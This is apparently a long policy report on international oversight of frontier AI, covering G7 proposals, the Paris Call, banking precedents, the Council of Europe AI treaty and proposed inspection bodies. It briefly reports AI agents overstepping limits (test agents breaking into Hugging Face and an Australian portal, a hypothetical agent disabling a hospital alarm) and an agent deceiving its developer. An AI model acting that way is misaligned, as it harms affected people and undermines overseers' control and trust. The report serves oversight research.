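The scheme was about access rather than safety, but it could help with oversight if a committee offered access only to governments that meet its standards. The United States currently controls that access and would have to let the committee decide who gets it.

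AI executives at Evian wanted international rules too. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an "international forum" where countries could draw up limits on AI, according to SecurityWeek. He asked governments not to leave the task to companies like his. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind instead proposed "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate with other democracies. By September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were planning a standards authority of their own.

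Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that governments should accept Hassabis's offer only if they and civil society help write the standards and someone can enforce them. According to the essay, common standards would serve the companies' interest in avoiding different rules in every country. That interest is a good reason not to let the companies write the standards alone, though it doesn't make common standards a bad idea.

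Canada made the most ambitious proposal. In mid-September, Prime Minister Mark Carney said it would make sense to create an AI body like the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations about it. On 22 September his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken with G7 counterparts that day about a "technology stability board". Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that the board would evaluate models before release, but that nobody had yet launched or announced it.

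The board Solomon describes would do much more than the FSB, which coordinates national regulators and recommends policies but doesn't inspect individual banks or approve their products. To test models before release, the board would need its own testers or borrowed ones, access to the models, and some way to respond to a bad result. A board more like the FSB would be easier to create, and it could watch for risks that spread between countries and identify unprepared governments. The FSB has already started to do this for AI. In August its chair, Andrew Bailey, warned G20 finance ministers that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development and release of frontier models, according to Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială avansată amenință stabilitatea financiară globală, avertizează șeful Băncii Angliei*.

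On the day of Solomon's talks, President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would reject any "globalist" plan to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke against new global governance structures the next day. Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, notes that the countries pushing hardest for global safeguards mostly use frontier AI rather than build it.

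### The October statement and the Paris Call

The G7 digital ministers met again online on 20 October, with AI security as one of two topics. France issued a chair's statement, which is the host's summary of the discussion and usually carries less weight than a joint declaration. 春夏冬, working from the Japanese government's provisional translation, reports that the ministers considered several ways to improve coordination. One was a dedicated high-level group that could bring officials together if a serious AI development unfolded quickly, but the ministers did not decide to create it.

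The statement's footnotes list four G7 channels that already deal with parts of the problem: a working group of digital officials, another of cybersecurity agencies, the financial Cyber Expert Group, and a group on cyber issues under the foreign ministers. If an AI agent broke into a foreign bank, all four might have a claim to the case, and a high-level group could decide which one takes the lead. But as a crisis committee of busy officials, it could not read company reports or supervise auditors between crises.

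The statement calls for members to take a coordinated approach to information about risks and incidents. It also recommends using existing work where possible, including the Hiroshima framework, the main standards bodies and an international network of government institutes that test AI. Using existing work would save time and money, but it would not fix the lack of checks on companies' reports.

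Three weeks later President Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants for talks on AI safety, some in person and some by video. The talks followed up on Evian, though they weren't a G7 meeting. They ended with the Paris Call for AI safety and security, a voluntary declaration that both governments and companies could sign. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) sets out the main pledges:

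- Everyone who signs will work on a common framework for evaluating advanced models, including for loss of control and for misuse in cyberattacks or weapons.
- Signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository.
- Developers will disclose known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and have ways to shut them down.
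- Signatories will strengthen early warnings about serious incidents and study a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
- Governments will set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

This covers disclosure, audits and incident reporting in more detail than any G7 text of 2026. However, the French presidency's announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology scholar at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he agreed with everything in the text but said it would not work without regulators to follow it up.

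The fullest list of signatories comes from the Canadian prime minister's office, as reported in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026). It names six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. BetaKit notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

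Other press accounts differ, partly because some count attendees and others count signatures. The leaders of Britain and Japan took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but their countries are not on the Canadian list. Global News, however, names Japan as an endorser. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, which fits better with Japan's absence from the Canadian list. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* adds that the participants included no official EU representative.

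Only two of the seven G7 members signed a declaration that one of them had organised. Any signatory can leave without penalty, so the other five members' reluctance suggests that a binding G7 scheme is a long way off. The companies' signatures are more encouraging, because a committee could begin with developers that have already agreed to outside testing and a common format for results, even if some of their governments haven't.

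### What the G7 can learn from banking

The best precedent for a strong G7 committee is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. G7 leaders created it at their Paris summit in 1989. It still has no treaty, and the OECD houses its secretariat. Within a year, it wrote 40 recommendations on matters such as checking customers' identities and reporting suspicious payments. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, an IPS Journal essay by a former G20 negotiator, cites it as proof that governments can build a new body quickly when they want to.

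The FATF gets countries to follow its recommendations through peer review, a procedure in which states examine one another:

1. Experts from other countries compare the laws of the country under review with the recommendations.
2. They spend about two weeks there, questioning officials, police and banks to find out whether the laws work in practice.
3. All members debate the experts' report before the task force publishes it.
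4. A country with serious weaknesses usually gets a year to improve. If it does too little, the task force puts it on a public "grey list" and agrees on a plan of reforms. The worst cases go on a "black list", and members apply extra checks or other countermeasures to them.

When the FATF lists a country, foreign banks tend to look harder at payments from it, so trade and investment become more expensive. Governments often pass reforms to get off the list, even though the FATF can't fine them or change their laws.

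A peer review of AI oversight could examine whether each government checks its developers' safety claims, investigates serious incidents and protects whistleblowers. It would suit the G7 because it needs only a small staff and reviewers wouldn't have to handle model weights. Reviewers could ask officials in Washington what they did after the Hugging Face attack, and officials in Brussels whether the AI Office had used its inspection powers.

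Listing would be much harder to copy. It works because almost every country needs the banks of the largest economies. No G7 member has ever been on either list. With frontier AI, the most important country to review is the United States, where most of the leading developers are, and other members have little they could threaten to withhold from it. The United States could use access to its chips and models to put pressure on smaller countries, but few of those have frontier developers to regulate. An AI task force would therefore have the least influence over the US government, even though its oversight matters most. Published criticism might still help, because members of Congress, insurers and journalists could use it.

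The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a weaker precedent than the Brookings essay suggests. According to the committee's own history, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten industrial countries set it up in 1974, after the failure of Herstatt, a German bank. The Brookings essay instead credits G7 leaders with creating it after the 2008 financial crisis. Basel III, a stricter set of rules on how much capital banks must hold, came after that crisis. The committee could write those rules fairly quickly because its members had worked together for more than 30 years, experience that a new AI committee would lack.

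Brookings is right that national regulators enforce Basel III. The Basel Committee's decisions have no legal force, so a standard binds a bank only after the bank's own country puts it into law. Basel III sets minimum core capital at 4.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets. A bank that falls short answers to its national supervisor, which may apply a stricter minimum. Countries can also adopt the standards late. The committee wanted the last parts of Basel III to begin in January 2023, but the EU started in January 2025 and Britain chose January 2027.

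| | Created | China's role | Who checks | What happens after a poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee | 1974, by central bankers | Member since 2009 | Other members | A published grade; national law decides the rest |
| FATF | 1989, by the G7 | Member since 2007 | Other countries' experts | Public listing and closer scrutiny by foreign banks |
| FSB | 2009, by the G20 | Member since 2009 | Other members | Published recommendations |
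| Hiroshima reporting | 2025, by the OECD for the G7 | None | Nobody | Nothing |

These bodies show that a committee can be effective without a treaty, but they took a long time to become so. The FATF published its first list of uncooperative countries in 2000, 11 years after its creation. A Basel-style standard for AI would also need a national law behind it, which the United States doesn't yet have for frontier developers.

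### Which tools would suit a committee?

Disclosure would be the easiest tool for the G7 to run, because the questionnaire and the website exist. The missing part is a review, and it would be cheap. If two reviewers each spent two weeks on every one of the 31 reports, the work would come to:

31 reports × 2 reviewers × 2 weeks = 124 person-weeks a year

About three full-time staff could ask companies to fill gaps in their reports, compare each report with the company's previous one, and look for contradictions with the safety frameworks that California and the EU require. They would catch vague or inconsistent answers but not a consistent lie, since they couldn't see the test logs. If members also made reporting compulsory, as da Mota and colleagues suggest, the committee would receive reports from companies that don't currently submit them.

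A committee could also pass incident reports between governments, which the October statement and the Paris Call both support. Each government would collect reports from companies under its own law and warn the others when a danger might spread. Members would have to agree on which events to share, appoint someone to answer the phone at any hour, and make sure they could legally pass on what companies had told them in confidence. A small secretariat could manage these tasks.

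A closed G7 network would leave out other countries that AI agents can harm. OpenAI's agents have hacked an Australian government data portal, according to NDTV's *Canada PM Says Lack Of Global Governance On AI An "Enormous Risk"*. Australia isn't a G7 member, so a closed network might not have warned it. The Hiroshima process has a "Friends Group" of supportive governments, which covered 69 countries and the EU by August 2026. The G7 could send urgent warnings to the whole group and share sensitive technical details only among members of the G7.

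For audits, the committee's natural role would be mutual recognition, by which one jurisdiction accepts another's audits. France, Germany and Italy all apply the EU's AI Act, so the G7 has five main jurisdictions to connect (Canada, the EU, Japan, Britain and the United States). Separate agreements between each pair would take:

5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 agreements

One common standard could replace all ten and spare developers from repeating the same audit. But there are few audit requirements to recognise yet, since the EU has no general yearly audit and, in the United States, only Illinois requires one, starting in 2028. The committee could instead begin with evaluations. Government institutes could divide up the tests, with Britain taking biological risks and Japan another subject, and share the results. This would achieve part of what Solomon wants without a new laboratory, although developers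 would still have to give the institutes access.

The G7 has done useful technical work on provenance, including the voluntary list of ingredients for AI systems that its cybersecurity agencies published in May. The ministers' declaration that month added talks among experts on detecting AI-made content. These may also improve a French "Meta-detector", a free tool that runs an image or text through several detectors at once. The right way to read its results isn't obvious. Suppose it used five independent detectors, each of which catches 95 percent of AI images and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine ones:

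genuine images that at least one detector flags = 1 − 0.99^5 = 4.9 percent

AI images that all five detectors flag = 0.95^5 = 77 percent

Treating a picture as fake whenever any of five detectors flags it would falsely accuse nearly five times as many honest photographers as using one detector. Requiring all five to agree would almost eliminate false accusations but miss nearly a quarter of the fakes. Real detectors often make the same mistakes, so combining them would help less than these figures suggest. A G7 committee could test such tools and publish advice on using them. It isn't well placed to certify content itself, because pictures come from everywhere and other organisations already manage the relevant technical standards.

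Licensing is the least suitable tool for the G7. A licence needs an authority that can refuse permission and a court that can hear an appeal, and the G7 has neither. Members could agree to apply the same criteria through their own laws, as they do with bank capital, but the American government would first have to drop its opposition to mandatory licensing. Even then, some members might want a G7 licence to give them access to American models, a decision the American government would want to keep for itself.

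### China and the American presidency

China's absence weakens some tools more than others. Disclosure and audits can help customers and regulators even if they cover only some developers. A hospital in Canada benefits from better information about Calder even if a company in Beijing doesn't report. A common rule that delayed dangerous models would be much harder to sustain, because developers would object that Chinese rivals could carry on.

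A G7 committee could only partly handle incident warnings. Members can protect one another without China, but they can't settle a case in which Chinese and American officials each suspect the other of a deliberate attack. The two governments discussed an emergency channel for such cases in September, but it wasn't yet operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In the same report, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson objected to closed, exclusive groups in AI. Beijing would probably see a G7 committee as one.

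The financial bodies dealt with this by admitting China later, but the FATF took 18 years, which is far too slow for a technology that changes every few months. A G7 committee could publish its questionnaire and incident form for anyone to use from the start, so that Chinese developers or regulators could adopt them without joining. Carney said on 18 November that he had discussed a framework for AI governance with President Xi Jinping, and that countries should at least develop ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents.

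The United States takes over the G7 presidency in January 2027. Its government, which opposes new structures of global governance, will then set the agenda and call the meetings, so it could leave the high-level group off the programme. The other members could keep meeting, but they would be coordinating oversight of companies that are mostly American without the American government.

Washington supports some cooperation on AI. In November it signed a declaration with nine partners on protecting AI supply chains, and Bessent said the United States and China would discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems. Only two of the nine partners, Britain and Japan, belong to the G7, which suggests that the administration prefers groups it chooses for a particular purpose. An American-led standards body similar to the one Hassabis described might therefore have a better chance in 2027 than Canada's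 board. It would include the government that matters most, but other members would have to accept standards that reflect American priorities and perhaps those of the companies.

Supporters of stronger rules could also turn that year to the G20, which includes China. Britain will hold the presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the top of the agenda. Carney has welcomed the plan, according to El Balad's *كندا*. But like the G7, the G20 lacks a treaty and a permanent secretariat, and its wider membership makes agreement harder.

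The reporting framework is better protected from these changes because the OECD runs it all year. The G7 could add a few reviewers and an incident contact list there, under a mandate of several years like the one it first gave the FATF. The United States would still have to agree, but only to a small extension of a system that its companies already use.

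## Could the Council of Europe host these tools?

Unlike the G7, the Council of Europe makes binding treaties. It is an organisation of 46 states, founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg, that works to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, but its members include all 27 EU countries as well as others such as Britain, Norway, Turkey and Ukraine. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which people can enforce against their own governments in the European Court of Human Rights.

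The organisation began work on an AI treaty in 2019, when a temporary committee studied whether one was feasible. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. According to the Council of Europe, all 46 members took part, along with the EU and 11 other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan. The resulting Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

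The negotiators disagreed about whether the treaty should cover private companies. The organisation's parliamentary assembly, PACE, had always wanted it to, while the United States reportedly pressed for a treaty limited to public authorities. Under the compromise, states must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must "address" the risks but can choose how. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces this treatment of public and private actors to the treaty's origins in the Council of Europe.

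### What the treaty asks of states

The Council of Europe treaty (2024) puts duties on governments, which must then act on developers through their own laws or policies. Five of its articles match the tools most closely.

| Article | What a state must do | Nearest tool |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Have adequate rules on transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-made content | Disclosure; provenance certification |
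| 14 | See that authorised bodies and, where appropriate, affected people get information about systems that could significantly affect human rights | Disclosure |
| 16 | Have risks assessed, monitored and documented, with tests before first use where appropriate | Audits |
| 25 | Exchange useful information about significant risks with other states in the treaty | Incident reporting |
| 26 | Give independent bodies the powers, expertise and resources to oversee compliance | Any tool in the state's own law |

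The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty is more specific, mentioning records of where training data came from, watermarks, audit and certification programmes, protection for whistleblowers, and access for independent auditors. But it presents these as options, so a state could ratify the treaty without adopting most of them. Article 16 of the treaty also directs states to consider whether some uses of AI need a ban or moratorium. No article requires developers to get a licence or gives international inspectors access to their offices.

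Suppose Calder's agent had switched off the alarm in a public hospital in Norway, and the treaty were in force there. Because the hospital is a public authority, Norway would have to ensure that someone had assessed and documented the agent's risks. If the accident violated the patients' rights, Norway would also have to give them an effective remedy and a national authority to complain to. The treaty would not set a deadline for Calder to report the accident, and nobody at the Council of Europe could demand Calder's logs.

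The patients couldn't bring a case in Strasbourg under the AI treaty, but they might be able to under the older human rights convention. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Turkey over a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people. The court held that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision, to protect life. It could apply the same reasoning to a government that ignored clear warnings about an AI system. However, such a ruling would come years after the harm, and the court has no power over the United States or China.

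Representatives of the states that have joined the treaty will follow up on it through a Conference of the Parties. The conference can hold public hearings, seek expert advice and make non-binding recommendations on how to apply the articles. Each state must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports cover what the government has done about public authorities and private companies, so Norway's would include its rules for Calder but not necessarily Calder's test results.

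### How HUDERIA assesses a risk

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence has also written a method, called HUDERIA (short for "human rights, democracy and the rule of law impact assessment"), for the risk assessments that the treaty calls for. Both companies and public bodies can use it. Britain's Alan Turing Institute prepared the original proposal, and the committee adopted the method in November 2024. Supporting materials for the first analysis of risks followed in February 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026).

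The OECD lists five stages. For the hospital's scheduling agent, they might go like this:

1. Preliminary scoping establishes what the agent does, which equipment it controls and whose rights it could affect.
2. An analysis of risk factors picks out its power to act without approval and its access to alarms.
3. Nurses and patients explain how the hospital works in practice, for example how few staff are on duty at night.
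4. A detailed assessment considers how badly a failure could hurt people, how many it could affect, how likely it is and whether anyone could undo the harm.
5. A mitigation plan takes away the agent's access to alarms, or makes a nurse approve each change.

The hospital would repeat the process when Calder updated the model or the agent got a new task. This could well have prevented the accident, because a nurse or engineer could have spotted the dangerous permission. HUDERIA also suits problems such as a recruitment system biased against certain groups, an example from Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact*.

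HUDERIA is less useful for deciding whether Calder should release the model. A general-purpose model could be used in thousands of settings, and a person asking it for help with a pathogen won't take part in a consultation. Calder would still need technical tests of what the model can do. HUDERIA is also voluntary. The Council of Europe describes it as guidance without legal effect and says it isn't meant to help interpret the treaty.

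### One ratification out of five

The treaty is not yet in force. On 23 October 2026, the Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a Dutch government record, listed one ratification and 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe members, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Albania was the latest to sign, in June. The EU ratified on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) confirms.

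The treaty takes effect once five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU isn't a member state. The treaty therefore needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. None of the 27 EU countries has signed in its own name. If they continue to leave the treaty to the EU, those three will have to come from other members, such as Andorra or Britain, whose ratifications count equally.

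The official Council of Europe (2024) text adds a waiting period of at least three months after the fifth ratification. If the four missing ratifications all arrived on 15 December 2026, the timetable would be:

- 1 April 2027: the treaty enters into force
- By 1 April 2028: the conference adopts its rules of procedure
- By 1 April 2029: the first five parties submit their reports

A Council of Europe leaflet lists "all G7 members" among the signatories, presumably counting the EU's signature for France, Germany and Italy, which haven't signed separately. The EU's ratification won't change much for developers, because the EU's declaration commits it to applying the treaty's duties to companies through its AI Act, which already binds them.

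### What a government could leave out

Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private companies, while Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". The second option could require very little, since according to the explanatory report a state may use voluntary measures and doesn't necessarily need new legislation. The US government could therefore argue that the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 meets much of the duty. The drafters expected states that chose this option to develop their approach over time, but the treaty sets no deadline. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty, but Concerns Remain* reports that the parliamentary assembly urged members to apply the treaty fully to companies when they ratify it.

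States also don't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and the treaty excludes national defence. If Calder sold the same model to a hospital and an intelligence agency, the treaty would cover the hospital's use but not necessarily the agency's. This is a serious gap for frontier AI, because the US government already treats its review of new models as a security matter and keeps the criteria secret.

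Research on systems that are not yet available for use is mostly exempt too, but not if testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The July attack on Hugging Face might fall outside the exemption, because OpenAI's test agents got into another organisation's systems and could have reached personal data. A test in which an agent deceived its developer without leaving the laboratory would probably remain exempt. Governments could still warn one another about the deception if they learned of it, because the duty to exchange information covers risks that arise in research.

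### Four older bodies and what they could lend

The Council of Europe already has bodies that run contact networks, examine governments, enter prisons and certify medicines. A committee on frontier AI could adopt methods from all of them, although some of those methods would need a new treaty.

The Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in Budapest in 2001, has about 80 parties, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. Each must keep a contact point available 24 hours a day to help foreign investigators find suspects and preserve computer data. The drafters built on a similar network that the G8 (the G7 plus Russia) had set up in 1997.

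This network is the best precedent for urgent incident reports. If police had suspected an American company's agents after the hack of the Australian data portal, they could have used it to ask US officials to have the company's logs preserved. The convention requires preservation for at least 60 days so that investigators have time to request the logs formally. But in 2014 the Cybercrime Convention Committee, through which the parties monitor the treaty, found that such requests typically took six to 24 months.

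The network also exists for criminal investigations, and an AI agent breaking into a computer may not be a crime if nobody intended it. The committee writes guidance notes on how the convention applies to new threats, so it could write one about AI agents without amending the treaty. Covering accidents that aren't crimes would probably take a new agreement, but countries already have the contact points and are used to answering requests through them.

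The Group of States against Corruption (GRECO) examines how governments prevent bribery and conflicts of interest. It uses peer reviews much like those of the Financial Action Task Force. About 18 months after a report, the government must show what it has done about each recommendation, and GRECO grades its progress. The United States joined in 2000.

The same procedure would suit disclosure laws and national oversight of audits. Reviewers could ask whether officials read the safety frameworks that developers file, whether they check redactions, and what happens when a developer fails to report an incident. The AI treaty lets the conference choose the format and process for national reports, so the conference could start with a common questionnaire and have other governments examine the answers. But it must adopt its rules by consensus, so one reluctant government could block even this first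 step.

**Detention.** The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture has much stronger powers. Once it has notified a government, its independent experts can visit any place where a public authority holds people, move around freely and interview detainees in private. Its reports stay confidential until the government agrees to publish them. If a government won't cooperate or improve conditions, the committee can decide by a two-thirds vote to make a public statement.

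Audits could copy this exchange of deep access for confidentiality. Visitors could read unredacted test logs and speak to engineers without a manager present, and the published report would leave out trade secrets. But finding a hidden version of a model may take a technical team months, far longer than a prison visitor needs to see and photograph a filthy cell. Short visits would work better for checking national regulators and auditors, for example by repeating a small part of an audit. States would also have to agree to a new treaty that let foreign experts into private laboratories.

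**Medicines.** The European Directorate for the Quality of Medicines and HealthCare does the most technical work of the four. A manufacturer can send it a file on an active ingredient, and its assessors check whether the tests in the European Pharmacopoeia, a book of legal quality standards, can control the ingredient's purity. If the tests are adequate, the directorate issues a certificate that drug regulators across Europe and in some other countries accept. It also inspects factories, many of them in Asia, and can suspend or withdraw a certificate after a bad inspection. Drug regulators still decide whether a medicine can be sold.

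A similar office could certify an AI model's provenance records or an auditor's competence, and national authorities could rely on those certificates in licensing decisions. The directorate also coordinates a network of national laboratories. When one of them tests a batch of vaccine, other European countries accept the result instead of repeating the test. If government AI institutes divided up model evaluations, as they could under the G7, they could accept one another's results in the same way. But all of this depends on agreed tests, which frontier AI mostly still lacks.

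### The case for and against Strasbourg

The strongest argument for hosting these tools at the Council of Europe is that its treaties can bind states. A state that has ratified a treaty can leave only by giving formal notice, and the obligation continues when the government changes. The AI treaty also allows for later agreements on particular subjects, so states could add a protocol on frontier models without renegotiating the rest. A few willing governments could start the protocol, though it would bind only the states that accepted it.

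Being European doesn't rule the Council out either, because countries outside Europe can join its treaties. The United States, which has never been a member, ratified the cybercrime convention in 2006. Non-European states that helped negotiate the AI treaty can join it directly. Others can join once it is in force, but only if every party agrees. China took no part in the negotiations, so a single party could keep it out. China also never joined the cybercrime convention, and it may not want to join a treaty about democracy and human rights.

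The rights mandate also limits the subject matter. It fits discrimination, surveillance and remedies for people harmed by AI systems. A stolen model or an AI-assisted pandemic also threatens the right to life, but preventing one involves security agencies, whose work states may exclude. The officials and lawyers who run human rights treaties aren't trained to evaluate frontier models. The Council of Europe (2026) announced a cooperation agreement with Microsoft, signed in October 2026, but an inspector couldn't depend on help from the companies it inspects. Britain's AI Security Institute would be a better source of experts if the British government agreed to lend them.

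The largest obstacle is that most frontier developers are American or Chinese, although France has Mistral and Google DeepMind is based in London. Britain and the EU could require foreign companies to accept checks before selling to their citizens, but this wouldn't cover a model used only inside a laboratory in California. American support looks unlikely for now. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law.

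The Council of Europe could therefore plausibly pass urgent incident warnings between governments and review how those governments oversee developers. Work on warnings could begin now in the Cybercrime Convention Committee, since the United States already belongs to it. Peer review of that oversight has to wait for the AI treaty's conference. Audits of companies would need a protocol and a technical staff that could take years to build. Licensing should stay with national authorities, as it would under the G7.

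## Would a new international organisation do better?

The G7 and the Council of Europe could host these tools only by extending mandates that governments wrote for other purposes. A new organisation could have the members and powers needed for frontier AI from the start, if enough governments agreed to create it. Researchers have proposed three main designs, which differ in whether inspectors would examine a government's oversight of its AI industry, the chips in data centres, or the models themselves.

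### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the inspection of companies to national regulators. They call this jurisdictional certification, and it would work in five steps:

1. The organisation writes minimum standards together with national regulators and developers.
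2. Each state puts the standards into its own law and licenses developers, large training runs and large data centres.
3. The state's regulator inspects the companies. A small state without enough experts can ask the organisation to do the technical work, but must still punish violations itself.
4. The organisation audits the state, checking whether its laws meet the standards and whether officials enforce them.
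5. Certified states refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop selling those states advanced chips.

For example, Trager and colleagues suggest licences for training runs above 10^24 FLOP and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The two thresholds are consistent, because 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. But by Erben and colleagues' cost estimate, such a run might cost only about $700,000, so an organisation founded today would need a much higher threshold.

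Auditing the state keeps foreign inspectors away from developers' secrets. A Chinese auditor working for the organisation could read an American regulator's procedures and enforcement records without seeing Calder's weights. But the auditor would have to rely on what the regulator chose to record, and a government that wants its companies to win has a reason to make its oversight look good.

A stricter version would certify only states that write the trade restrictions into their own laws. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. These laws would make punishment automatic, and a government that wanted to spare a friendly country would have to change its law first. But Trager and colleagues warn that if one of the largest markets left, others might drop their restrictions too.

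### A state loses its certificate

Suppose an invented country, Varenia, holds a certificate. It has a data centre with 40,000 H100 chips, and its AI companies export $2 billion of products and services a year. Calder rents the data centre to train its next model. The organisation's auditors find that two officials handle every licence, that they approved Calder's run without reading its test plan, and that nobody checked whether the run matched the application. The organisation gives Varenia a year to improve, but Varenia does nothing and its certificate lapses.

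A hospital group in a certified country can no longer buy scheduling software that uses Calder's new model, but it can keep using the older model, which Calder trained elsewhere. If 80 percent of Varenia's AI exports went to certified states, its companies could lose $1.6 billion in sales a year. A competent regulator might cost $20 million a year, so Varenia's government would have a strong reason to fund one.

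The chip ban would take longer to hurt. Varenia still has its 40,000 chips, and at 40 percent utilisation they could finish a run at the American states' threshold in ten weeks:

10^26 FLOP ÷ (40,000 × 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second) = 6.25 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 72 days

Varenia would fall behind only as newer chips came out that it couldn't buy.

The import ban would also be hard to apply. Customs officers can't tell where a model was trained by looking at the software, so they would depend on the seller's own provenance records. A company in a certified country could train its own model on a Varenian model's answers and leave that out of the record. The proposed rule is also so broad that, read literally, it could stop a car at the border because an engineer had used Calder's model to write the code for its brakes. A ban limited to the models and the services that run them would be easier to defend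 and enforce.

### How aviation and shipping do it

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and airports. It publishes the results but leaves the grounding of airlines to national authorities. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that a country's oversight falls below ICAO standards, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The EU and China have related policies.

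Shipping works similarly. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) audits states, and other states can then detain or turn away ships from a country that falls short. The IMO and ICAO also help states improve. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there to fix a serious safety problem.

These systems show that states will accept outside audits of their own regulators when access to foreign markets depends on the result. Market access is harder to deny to an AI model, which can reach users over the internet, than to an aircraft, which officials can stop when it lands. The United States also has leverage in aviation because it can easily do without most foreign airlines, whereas many countries would struggle to do without American models.

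Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding, to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. This is weak evidence for audits of states, because aircraft and navigation improved greatly over the same period and ICAO began compulsory safety audits only in 1999. The IMO made its audits compulsory in 2016, more than half a century after it began work.

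### Would the import bans be legal?

Most trading nations belong to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit when a member can refuse another's products. Trager and colleagues argue that the bans would probably be legal, because the rules give weight to international standards and allow measures that protect life and health. A WTO panel would consider how important the goal is, how much the ban contributes to it, how much the ban restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues are themselves proposing the bans, and an older dispute suggests that the outcome would depend on the details.

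In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. This policy closely resembles jurisdictional certification. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way the United States applied it. The United States had insisted on essentially the same rules that it imposed at home, and had turned away shrimp from uncertified countries even when the boats used turtle-safe equipment. It then made serious efforts to negotiate and agreed to accept comparably effective programmes, and in 2001 the Appellate Body upheld the revised version.

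An AI ban would therefore stand a better chance if states could meet the standard in different ways, and if a careful developer in Varenia could get its own model approved. But approving individual developers would require the organisation to inspect companies, which Trager and colleagues want to avoid.

They also rely on an exception for measures that a state considers necessary for its essential security. The main clause they cite applies in wartime or another emergency in international relations, and WTO panels have insisted on deciding for themselves whether such an emergency exists. A further complication is that models customers use over the internet probably count as services, while the WTO agreement that gives the most weight to international standards covers only goods.

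An illegal ban could still last for years. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked new appointments. A government that loses before a panel can therefore appeal and leave the dispute unresolved.

### An inspectorate for chips

Belfield models an International AI Agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets nuclear standards, inspects nuclear sites and promotes peaceful uses of the technology. The AI agency's inspectors would start by comparing what developers publish with what they promised and what independent testers found. Later they would monitor chips remotely, and eventually visit the largest data centres to check for tampering with the monitoring. Under an accompanying Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to states the agency found compliant.

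Chips are fairly easy to count. Belfield thinks a registry could begin with reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the manufacturer TSMC, and inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip. Suppose someone has secretly removed 2,000 chips from a registered stock of 100,000, about as many as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. If inspectors look for 150 chips chosen at random:

chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95 percent

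Inspectors could also check a chip's location by sending it a coded question and timing the answer. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so:

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that responds within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away by cable. One smuggled 7,000 kilometres away would need at least 70 milliseconds. The extra delay for a chip diverted from Europe to China would be thousands of times longer than the few microseconds Belfield gives, which makes the diversion easier to detect.

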